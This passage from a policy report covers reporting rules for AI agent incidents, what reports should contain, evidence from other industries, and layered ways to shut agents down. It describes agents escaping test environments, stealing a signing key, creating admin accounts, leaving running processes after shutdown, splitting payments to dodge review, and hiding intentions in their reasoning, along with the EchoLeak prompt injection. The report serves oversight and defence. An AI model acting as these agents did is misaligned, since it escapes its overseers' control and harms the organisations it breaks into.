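| H.R. 9917 | Bill | Large commercial operators of costly AI systems | Department of Homeland Security | 15 days | Non-public information exempt from disclosure |
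| October guidance of NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Mainly organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Affected parties, government and the public | None | Public sharing where appropriate, as early as feasible |

#### European Union

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. This year's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, according to Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*. Those requirements are in Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But Article 73 applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and Chapter III also contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A provider could therefore argue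 that it has nothing to report on until the postponed rules begin. For most companies, it is better to treat Article 73 as a duty to prepare for than as one that already produces reports.

Article 55 is already having an effect because it covers general-purpose models directly. It requires reports without undue delay, and the EU's Code of Practice sets the deadlines. After learning of an incident, a company that has signed the Code has two days to file a first report on a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It updates the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident continues and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A company that has not signed the Code must still report under Article 55 but can meet the duty in other ways.

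Pustozerova and colleagues note that a company that makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it reports to the AI Office, not to a national authority. This could cover many agents sold by large AI companies. An agent that a small firm builds on someone else's model would fall under the national authorities, but only if it counted as high-risk.

#### United States

New York amended its law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Their reporting deadlines still differ widely, so a developer that serves both states will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline for any incident that both laws cover.

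H.R. 9917 would apply only to companies that run an AI system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. The duty to report would begin only after the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule, which the bill requires within 90 days. The department would also revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, which would let it keep covering powerful systems if falling computing costs took them below the $100 million threshold.

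None of these measures would require the wholesaler to report anything. The state laws and H.R. 9917 apply to developers or large operators, and paying invoices is not among the AI Act's high-risk uses. The Act does require a company that uses a high-risk system to inform the provider of a serious incident. That duty would not cover the wholesaler, so the AI company would find out about the problem only if the wholesaler or the software firm told it.

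Cybersecurity law may also require victims to report some of the same events. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened. A power company that an agent broke into would therefore have to report even if the agent's developer did not. The duty is not yet in effect. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October and that it was still under review on 11 November. CISA has meanwhile improved its existing form, with detailed questions about malware, hacking techniques, social engineering and insider threats. An agent that acts without instructions does not fit easily into any of those categories. A separate Senate bill would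 require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

### When the clock starts

All these deadlines start with knowledge of the incident or its likely cause. H.R. 9917 counts from when a company "becomes aware" of an incident, and SB 53 from when the developer discovers it. Article 73 requires a report as soon as the provider establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. Its outer limit runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

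It can be hard to say when a large organisation knows something. OpenAI could be said to have become aware in May, when one team noticed agents on the internet; on 5 July, when responders found that agents controlled an internal service; or on 20 July, when staff made the connection with Hugging Face.

If the reporting period had started with the discovery on 5 July, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, and a seven-day deadline on 12 July, while it was under way. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the day the agents returned to the internet and three days before they entered Hugging Face's systems. An authority might not have acted on the report in those three days, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down by 8 July what the agents had done, and might have asked whether it was wise to resume the tests.

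However, the discovery of 5 July was probably not reportable under any of the laws or under H.R. 9917. It harmed no outsider, it happened in a test, and nobody had yet found a risk of catastrophe. It does fit the October guidance's definition of a control incident, which includes internal events, but that guidance is voluntary and sets no deadline. A short deadline would be most useful for early warnings like this, but existing deadlines apply mainly to events that have already done serious damage.

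A company with 72 hours to report will often get the cause wrong, as Anthropic did in the first account of its break-ins, published within a week of finding them. Writing the report may also take engineers away from containing the incident. The usual solution is a short first notice followed by a fuller account. The AI Act allows an incomplete initial report, California lets developers amend theirs, and the Code of Practice sets a schedule of updates. H.R. 9917 mentions only one report.

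### Telling victims and the public

Article 73, SB 53 and H.R. 9917 require reports to an authority, but none of them requires the reporting company to tell the organisation whose systems its agent entered. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, sometimes do. H.R. 9917 requires notice to operators and users only after the government orders a shutdown. The two companies that Anthropic reached after its first review had noticed nothing, so a confidential report to federal or California authorities might have left them uninformed for longer.

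The October guidance does address victims. According to the National Law Review's summary, its three reporting practices work as follows.

- *Affected parties.* The organisation notifies everyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not the final target. It gives their responders timelines and transcripts, and shares lessons with the other companies that built or tested the agent.
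- *Government.* The organisation first meets its legal duties, such as cybersecurity reports to CISA and to law enforcement. It then voluntarily sends details of control incidents and near misses to the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, and not only on which systems it compromised.
- *The public.* The organisation publishes what it is required to, on the required timelines. The Vanguard USA describes this practice more broadly, as sharing details where appropriate and as early as feasible.

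Notifying intermediate targets is also sensible, because agents often use one organisation's machines to reach another. Claude Mythos 5, for example, entered a security company using credentials from a computer that had run its malicious package. The owner of that computer needs to change its credentials even though the agent was after something else.

The guidance also recommends that organisations give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. This would have helped the volunteer in the invented example, who saw an agent try to plant a back door. SB 53 gives the public a similar route to the state. But the volunteer may not know who runs the agent, and neither measure solves that problem. In its announcement of 16 July, Hugging Face could not identify an agent's owner either.

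Public incident reports would expose weaknesses before developers had repaired them, and companies would write them with lawsuits in mind. But confidentiality prevents the public from checking whether companies report what they should. California's anonymised yearly summaries will give outsiders some information. H.R. 9917 has no equivalent for ordinary incident reports, so outsiders might not even learn how many the department had received.

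### What a useful report contains

The legal minimum for what a report must contain is low. California requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. H.R. 9917 requires "a report" and leaves any further detail to the rule. An authority can count incidents with this information, but can't work out why an agent misbehaved or whether other agents will do the same.

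Ezell and colleagues start from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to an individual's error. They divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools and the information the agent found. Cognitive errors occur when the agent fails to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. An incident usually has causes in more than one group, and each needs a different fix. After a prompt injection, for example, the developer can improve how the software filters incoming text, and the deployer can block the website that carried the injected instruction.

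To identify the causes of an incident, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. Ezell and colleagues separate what should go in the report from what a company should keep and show to investigators on request. This separation is practical because an agent's full record may contain customers' private messages or the developer's trade secrets.

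Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts from universities and industry what a report should contain after someone attacks an agent. They add several items missing from older AI reporting forms. An incident with a simple AI system may consist of one input and one bad output, but an agent's incident develops over many steps and may involve several models, stored memories and other agents. Since an agent combines tools and data as it works, the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing.

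The wholesaler's agent split an $8,000 bill into two payments of $4,000, and this example shows what each item could contribute. The first three rows of the table follow Ezell and colleagues, and the rest follow the expert study.

| Information | What it could reveal about the split payment |
|---|---|
| Activity logs | What the agent read, how it reasoned and what it sent to the bank, in order |
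| System documentation | Whether the $5,000 limit was in the instructions or in the harness's code |
| Tool information | Whether the bank connection allowed two payments against one invoice |
| Autonomy | What the agent could do without approval, and whether it used all of that freedom |
| Delegation | Whether it passed the second payment to another agent, and with whose permissions |
| Memory | Whether a note from an earlier run recorded that small payments avoid review |
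| Interactions between agents | Whether an agent in another department had suggested the method |

The entry on memory could change how the wholesaler responds. If the agent came up with the idea afresh, retraining the model or moving the limit into code might fix the problem. If it acted on a stored note, the wholesaler also has to find and delete the note, or the agent may do the same thing after a restart. A report that described only the two payments would not show which of these happened.

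A model's written reasoning is one of the most informative records but also one of the least reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed its plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. They also cite evidence that penalising a model for such reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. Anthropic was wrong about its own break-ins partly because it took its models' reasoning at face value. According to the National Law Review, the October guidance has people verify the key facts and uses models from a different family to cross-check the analysis.

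Records kept outside the agent provide a further check on what it did. TechRadar recommends using the logs of the systems that receive an agent's requests, because the agent does not write them. When a vendor hosts a company's agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps, and the company holds the logs of its own accounts and databases. For the split payment, the software firm has the agent's reasoning and the bank has proof of what it paid, so a complete report needs both. Investigators then have to match up the records, which is difficult because the computers' clocks may be set to different times.

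These records also have to be kept until someone needs them. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have logs that are kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify fields for tool use, memory changes or delegation. They also warn that six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually.

Keeping everything for years would create other dangers. A full record of an agent with access to a mailbox includes a copy of much of that mailbox, and EU data protection law limits how long a company can hold it. The experts warned that incident reports could leak private data and that attackers might target the reporting system, which would hold descriptions of how to make agents fail. Regulators also haven't settled what reports are for. Reproducing an incident requires the exact versions of the model and its tools,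 while evidence for a court requires proof that nobody has altered the records. An authority that only wants to spot trends could use much less detailed reports.

Both lists of contents are proposals. The expert study concerns attacks more than agents that go wrong unprompted, although it suggests that its description of an agent could also serve for cases like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. American practice is at an early stage. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work. Until an authority sets a common format, two companies could report the same fault in such different terms that nobody would notice it was the same.

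## Does incident reporting make AI agents safer?

No published study appears to show that incident reporting has reduced incidents involving AI agents or any other AI systems. The reporting laws in California and the EU are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects. The case for reporting depends on an argument about how it should work and on the mixed experience of other industries.

### How a report could prevent the next failure

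Suppose fifty other companies use the invoice agent that split the wholesaler's $8,000 bill into two payments to avoid a clerk's review. Reporting could help in three steps.

1. *One company sees the fault.* The wholesaler's clerk notices the two payments, and the wholesaler corrects its own settings. The other companies still have the fault and don't know it.
2. *A report reaches the others.* The wholesaler tells the software firm or an authority, which warns the fifty companies. They can move the payment limit into code before their own agents get around it.
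3. *A pattern appears.* A hospital reports that its purchasing agent split a large order, and a travel company reports the same of an expensive booking. Each case looks like a local mistake, but together they suggest that the underlying model tends to divide tasks to get under a limit. Only the AI company can correct that.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists several benefits of reporting, including quick warnings, pattern detection, and data that lets regulators assess risks for themselves. Regulators currently depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's chief executive, who warned publicly in 2023 about biological risks from AI while the internal studies behind the warning stayed private.

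Reports about agents could be especially valuable because thousands of agents may run on one model. A developer that corrects the model can improve all of them, whereas when a pilot reports a mistake, every other pilot has to learn the lesson separately. But correcting a model is less certain than repairing ordinary software, because the correction may make a bad action rarer without ruling it out.

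Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that collecting information about incidents does not reduce risk by itself. Somebody also has to work out the cause, and somebody who controls the model, the harness or the deployment has to change it, and any of these steps can fail.

### What other industries have measured

The most thorough comparison is *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews reporting in nine American industries. Aviation is the usual model. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, regularly warns the industry about hazards, and has revealed information that was not available elsewhere. The system removes reporters' identities, and the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions.

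These achievements show that people will report if they trust the system and that their reports contain useful information, but not how many accidents the system prevented. A fall in accidents would not show this either, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

This reporting model has also failed to transfer to railways. The US railway regulator set up a similar scheme, which NASA also runs, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

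Hospital data supports collecting reports of near misses. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. A system that accepts only reports of serious harm would discard most of this information. However, these figures cover only what staff reported and don't measure whether patients became safer as a result.

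The best evidence that reporting affects outcomes comes from data breaches. Kesari (2023), whose study Wei and Heim describe, found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. The laws may have worked because companies became more careful rather than because they learned anything. Kesari also found a loophole in states that exempted encrypted data, where companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The exclusion for testing in H.R. 9917 could create a similar loophole.

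The evidence from aviation therefore suggests that voluntary reports can produce knowledge, while the evidence from breach laws suggests that compulsory reports can change companies' behaviour. For AI agents, the effect on companies' behaviour seems more likely to carry over in the near future. Several of the 2026 break-ins followed from open internet connections and alerts that staff did not act on, and a company that expected to have to report such failures would have had more reason to prevent them.

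The aviation model faces several obstacles in AI. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details about their models. Labour unions help run some of aviation's voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. Aviation incidents happen within one industry, while a single AI model can cause incidents in a hospital, a bank and a software company at the same time. Finally, aviation's regulator works closely with the companies it regulates. If an AI regulator did the same, critics might reasonably worry that the companies would gain too much influence over it.

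### Choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems by seven features. The table applies them to the aviation system and to California's SB 53.

| Feature | Options | Aviation Safety Reporting System | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Closer to accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees or governments | Pilots, controllers and others report to NASA | Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services; the public may also report |
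| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety, and some theft of or tampering with models |
| How far the risk has developed | From a hazard to a near miss to actual harm | Mostly errors and near misses | Mostly actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Exempt from public records law |
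| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action | Warnings and shared lessons | Anonymised yearly summaries |

A reporting system's goal affects most of the other choices in its design. A system meant for learning needs candid reports from people who may have made the mistake, so it usually offers them protection, while one meant for accountability needs the power to penalise them. Few systems manage both, and Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need two systems.

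The recipient matters for the same reason. NASA does not regulate airlines, which helped pilots to trust it. A regulator may even want to discourage reports if a large number would make it look ineffective. Like the aviation system, the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary and includes near misses, and it directs reports to two bodies that do not regulate AI developers. But voluntary guidance cannot give companies legal immunity, and that protection is a large part of why the aviation system works.

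#### The case for a hybrid system

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that each kind of reporting misses too much when used alone. It found that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reports left out incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. It proposes three channels:

- *Mandatory reporting*, in which companies must report the incidents that regulations list.
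- *Voluntary reporting*, in which people and organisations report events that the regulations do not cover.
- *Citizen reporting*, in which members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups report what they have seen or suffered.

One government body would set minimum requirements for all three, and agencies in different sectors would adapt them. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents and recommend changes, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after a plane crash. That board has no regulatory power, which makes companies more willing to cooperate with it. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication about the US government, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a similar five-member board for major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI.

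Evidence from other industries fits a hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting fairly well. An estimated 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's MedWatch database come from companies that are legally required to file them, so voluntary reports alone would have given the regulator little information. But a requirement to report only serious harm would leave out near misses, which make up most hospital reports.

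More channels also bring more paperwork. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. In a simpler arrangement, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the right agency. An AI incident reporting system could also have a single point of contact while still applying different rules to different reports.

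### Objections and replies

#### Lawsuits could make companies report less

A company that reports a failure may be creating evidence for a lawsuit against it. Fear of liability is among the most common reasons that people and companies give for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. This fear can also lead a company to record less, because its logs could be used as evidence in court.

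The usual reply is that reports should be protected. A confidential system, in which the recipient knows who reported but tells nobody else, suits AI agents better than an anonymous one, because investigators will almost always need to ask the reporting party for logs. Legal protection can harm victims, though, since a company that an agent has broken into may need the evidence to recover its losses. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the report out of court but allow the underlying logs as evidence. Reporting would then leave the developer no worse off, and the victim could still get any evidence that would have been available without the report.

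#### Too many reports could overwhelm the recipient

If every odd action by an agent counted as an incident, an authority could receive more reports than it could read. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous reporting duties can discourage people from reporting or fill the system with poor information. They recommend requiring reports of narrowly defined, severe events and keeping other reports voluntary.

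A reporting system can still work when it receives many reports. The two million aviation reports amount to roughly 40,000 a year, and NASA's staff still find hazards among them. AI agents could produce far more if software filed the reports automatically, which CSET wants governments to explore. Filtering reports in stages would help. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, generally expects countries to have a national reporting system before they join its international one, so that only lessons of wider interest reach the international system.

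Narrow definitions cause problems if they are also vague. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects carmakers had to hand over, they denied that defects existed or affected safety. One later voluntarily recalled vehicles for the same faults the regulator had investigated. If a regulator kept a list of examples and updated it as new kinds of failure appeared, AI companies would have less room for such denials.

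#### Details could help attackers

A public report that agents sometimes split payments would help a fraudster only a little, but one that included the exact hidden instruction that made an agent pay the wrong account would show the fraudster how to repeat the attack. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they often wait until the maker has repaired it before publishing the details. That is harder with a language model, because a repair may only make the attack less likely to work, and there may never be a completely safe date to publish.

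Authorities and industry groups can share details with the organisations that need them and give everyone else a summary. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent, shows a drawback of this approach. Researchers demonstrated that an email with hidden instructions could make the agent reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues explain that the public notices describe the attack but omit the information outsiders would need to work out why the agent complied or whether the fix was adequate. An independent investigator with confidential access to that information could check the fix without helping attackers.

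#### No single company may see the whole incident

When several companies supply parts of one agent, each may see too little to recognise an incident. Sidhu and colleagues list partner companies, cloud providers and the makers of downstream applications among those who may have some of the evidence. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A system that relied only on developers' monitoring would probably miss a large share of incidents.

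Other industries deal with this by taking reports from many sources. The US aviation regulator's systems capture an estimated 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of those reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of them and added information to another 7%.

People tend to complain to the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had a problem with a product, 81% had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. A clerk with a misbehaving invoice agent will probably call the software firm, which then has to pass the complaint on.

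Employees are another source of incident reports, particularly when a company does not want to report or its leaders do not know what staff have noticed. Through a confidential channel, for example, staff at OpenAI could have told the leaders responsible for incident response, or an outside body, about the warning signs one team saw in May. Employees often stay silent because they fear retaliation, and some fear it even when reporting is anonymous, so the channel would also need rules that protect the people who use it.

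### Why agents' failures are hard to learn from

Even an honest and prompt report may not show why an agent failed. NIST's Internal Report 8621, a summary of its May 2026 workshop, gives several reasons for this. They are the views of people from government, industry, universities and civil society, not experimental results, but the incidents of 2026 support some of them.

According to ExecutiveGov's account of the report, an agent may act differently if investigators run it again under similar conditions. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and a small difference early in a task can lead to a different action an hour later. The mailbox or website the agent was using may also have changed. Anthropic had this problem when it replayed its break-ins. Investigators therefore have to replay an incident many times and estimate how often the agent misbehaves. A single replay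 is not enough to prove what caused the original incident or to clear the agent.

MeriTalk reports that workshop participants also saw a tension between keeping prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigations and protecting the sensitive material in them. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. The false police tip came to light after 72 days, more than twice the 30-day default.

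Removing names from the logs only partly protects people's privacy, because attackers can sometimes work out whom the remaining data describes. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases or financial decisions. This rule seems sensible for the wholesaler, whose agent handles money but doesn't need to read the staff's personal email.

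Ordinary security monitoring covers networks, computers and user accounts, so it may also miss a prompt injection, a change in a model's behaviour or an unauthorised action by an agent. When the wholesaler's agent splits a payment, it uses the correct password on the correct computer and sends two valid instructions to the bank, so nothing about the connection looks suspicious. The evidence is in the text the agent read and the steps it took between reading the invoice and paying it.

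Workshop participants recommended recording activity at that level, which the report calls "reasoning-layer telemetry". Such records would help if investigators checked any written reasoning against the agent's actions. Participants also said that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may hold the technical records. They recommended contracts that require suppliers to preserve evidence, notify customers of incidents and allow audits. A small wholesaler has little power to negotiate such terms, so the terms will probably spread only if large customers or governments insist on them first.

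NIST plans to update its general incident guidance and may revise its guidance on log management and information sharing. It also plans exercises and a standing group where organisations can compare experiences. MeriTalk notes that the plan has no deadlines.

### What the public databases can show

Several public databases already collect AI incidents, mostly from the news. The table gives their size when researchers last counted them.

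| Database | Size | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,505 records in June 2026 | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system |
| AIAAIC Repository | 2,249 records in June 2026 | Publicly reported harm and controversies |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by April 2026 | News of harm, and of events that could plausibly lead to it |
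| Agent Incident Registry | 487 records by September 2026 | Publicly disclosed events involving agents, including research demonstrations |

The figures for the first two come from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), and those for the OECD's monitor from *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The totals are not comparable because the databases use different definitions and sometimes treat a series of related events as one story.

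Incident databases, even those built from incomplete public sources, can reveal kinds of failure that tests have overlooked. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compared their records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. An attacker triggers the failure in every test case, but the registry holds 92 safety failures that involved no attacker. A developer that relied on InjecAgent alone would not learn how its agent behaves when nobody is attacking it.

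The databases are much less useful for finding causes. Ezell and colleagues note that the databases lack logs, system details and information about tools. In their example, the same self-driving vehicle has two accidents, one after braking unexpectedly and the other after misreading a stop sign. A database might record both as collisions with similar injuries, though they would need very different fixes.

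The databases also cannot show how often agents fail. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out that journalists cover events that are new, emotional or clearly harmful, so technical failures by agents often go unrecorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that news coverage favours large, English-speaking companies. Its data links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. That may reflect OpenAI's size and fame as much as the safety of its products.

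Percentages from these collections can also mislead. Of the 336 records in the Agent Incident Registry in which a generative AI agent took action, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. This percentage does not show how often agents' mistakes cause harm, because the registry includes many demonstrations by researchers who set out to show that an attack was possible without hurting anyone. Kumar and colleagues caution that the percentage describes their collection and not the risk of using an agent.

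Researchers can't turn incident counts into rates without knowing how much people use the systems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a method that combines incident counts with estimates of use, then corrects for the delay before an incident enters the database and for changes in public attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, notes that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while people report failures less once they become routine. It suggests that under-reporting is probably by far the larger problem.

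A new duty to report will probably increase the number of recorded incidents at first, even if agents are becoming safer, because companies will disclose events they would previously have kept private. Researchers were able to study data breach laws by comparing states with different rules, but this will be harder with AI because the same few developers serve every state and are likely to follow the strictest rule everywhere. A more direct measure would be how often agents fail in a way that someone has already reported. If these repeat failures became less frequent while use of agents grew, that would be reasonable evidence that companies were learning from the reports.

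## What does it take to stop an AI agent?

People can stop an AI agent at several layers, from the instructions its model receives to the supply of the model. Stopping the agent at one layer usually leaves something running at another, and different organisations control different layers. A dependable stop therefore combines several layers.

### Six layers of shutdown

The table assumes that a software firm runs the harness of the wholesaler's invoice agent and that an AI company hosts the model.

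| Layer | Who controls it | What it halts | What it can leave running | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to stop | Anyone who can give the agent instructions | The agent's next step, if the model complies | Queued actions and other agents; everything, if the model does not comply | Very little |
| Ending the harness process | The software firm | All further steps by that process | Queued actions, other processes and copies | The task in progress |
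| Revoking credentials | The owner of each account, here the wholesaler | New actions through those accounts | The agent itself, and any access it has by other means | Other software with the same credentials |
| Cutting network access | Whoever runs the machines | Contact with outside systems | Local work, and programs the agent has placed elsewhere | Other software on the same network |
| Stopping the model's computation | The company that hosts the model | Every step that needs the model on that host | Queued actions, and copies on other hosts | Other customers' agents, unless the host can single one out |
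| Withdrawing the model from all users | The developer | Every agent that gets the model through the developer | Queued actions, and copies outside the developer's control | Every customer's work |

An instruction to stop is easy to give and lets the agent finish tidily, but it relies on the model to comply, and the model may be the part at fault. In interim advice of 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations not to rely on prompts alone. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency also warned an agent on a long task can lose important constraints when its software compresses earlier text to make room for more. For example, if a clerk writes "no more payments today" at nine o'clock, the instruction may be gone from the model's input by noon.

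Ending the harness process does not require the model's cooperation, because the model can reach the bank only through the harness. Finding every process is difficult, because business software often restarts automatically and an agent may have started other programs. When OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs on 19 July, it also had to block new runs from starting. Early the next day, responders shut down six more bundles of running software that the agents had created.

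Revoking an agent's credentials works wherever the agent is running, because the bank refuses a cancelled key. The wholesaler can also do this without waiting for a supplier. *Setting up an AI agent correctly*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes a kill switch of this kind, which immediately removes an agent's access to databases and other systems.

This layer is weaker if agents share credentials or can create new ones. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the internal software service that became the agents' message board. In June, agents exploited a flaw to turn that credential into administrator access, then created accounts of their own. On 13 July they stole the key with which the service signed its access tokens. Anyone holding that key could produce new valid tokens, so cancelling the old ones was no longer enough. Responders removed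 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials limited to its task. This would also let an operator cut off one agent without affecting the others.

Cutting an agent's network access stops it from reaching outside systems, but doesn't stop programs it has already placed on them. By 9 July, OpenAI's agents controlled a software container belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and they used it to launch part of the attack on Hugging Face. Blocking OpenAI's network would have cut the agents off from that container, but any program they had left there could have kept running. A network block can also be broad, as on 20 July, when OpenAI initially blocked all outbound connections from the environment where its research agents ran, whether or not a workload had misbehaved.

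The NCSC ranks network restrictions in four levels. At the strictest level, an agent has no external network access and uses a locally hosted model. This makes escape much harder, but disconnecting the internet would not stop the agent, because it doesn't need the internet to run. Someone would have to end its process or stop the model's computation.

The wholesaler can stop the model from running for its own agent by cancelling its account with the AI company. The AI company can stop the model for everyone, but may not be able to tell which requests come from the misbehaving agent. A model may also have several versions. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it. It moved the affected versions into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations, which made an accidental restart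 less likely.

The Hugging Face case offers little evidence about withdrawing a model that many businesses use, because the research model had no customers and OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its products. Withdrawing the model behind the invoice agent would stop the work of every other business that relies on it, so a developer would have reason to hesitate. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). A developer cannot withdraw copies of an open-weight model that other people already hold.

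### Stopping the invoice agent

Suppose the wholesaler's agent is again paying old invoices twice. The clerk calls the software firm, which ends the harness process within a minute, but four problems remain.

- *A payment already sent.* The bank has sent $3,200 to a supplier. None of the six layers can bring it back, so the wholesaler has to ask the bank or the supplier to return it.
- *A queued update.* At midnight the accounting system will apply the agent's changes to the bank details of six suppliers. The system has already accepted these changes, so someone has to cancel them there.
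- *A delegated subtask.* The agent has asked a second agent to email suppliers about missing invoices. The second agent is a separate process with its own password, and it will go on writing to suppliers until somebody stops it too.
- *A copy running at another provider.* The software firm keeps a standby copy with a second cloud provider, which takes over if the first copy stops responding. Ending the first process starts the second, which continues down the same list of invoices.

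If the wholesaler had revoked the bank credential first, the standby copy could not have paid anyone. For this agent, the best order is probably to revoke the bank credential, end both copies, and then search for queued updates and delegated work. For an agent that was leaking customer records, the first step would be to cut the network.

The search depends on a record of everything the agent has started, and organisations may not have one. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, leaves to future work the question of how to retire an agent safely, including how to end its background tasks and any agents working under it (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Without a settled method for planned retirement, an emergency stop is likely to miss some of these tasks and agents too.

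### Stopping and reversing

Reversing an agent's actions usually takes longer and involves more organisations than stopping the agent. After OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, it wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised. It also began rebuilding the surrounding cluster, database and storage, and arranged to preserve and remove files that agents had left on another company's public storage service. Some effects cannot be reversed. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials but could not undo the copying of its private source code.

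Bengio and colleagues assign the duty of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment in which it runs, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both. This is sensible, but it would leave a gap in the wholesaler's case, because the software firm runs the agent and only the wholesaler can ask its bank to recall a payment. The two companies would need to agree in their contract who does what, and how quickly.

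Bengio and colleagues also describe a proposal from Google Cloud for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them together. One group might contain a payment, the matching entry in the accounts and an email to the supplier. Software can delete the entry, but the bank may refuse to recall the payment, and the supplier may already have read the email. For actions like these, a delay would be more useful than an undo button. If the agent's connection to the bank held every payment for an hour, an operator who stopped the agent within that hour could also cancel the payment.

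### Why the stop should be outside the agent's control

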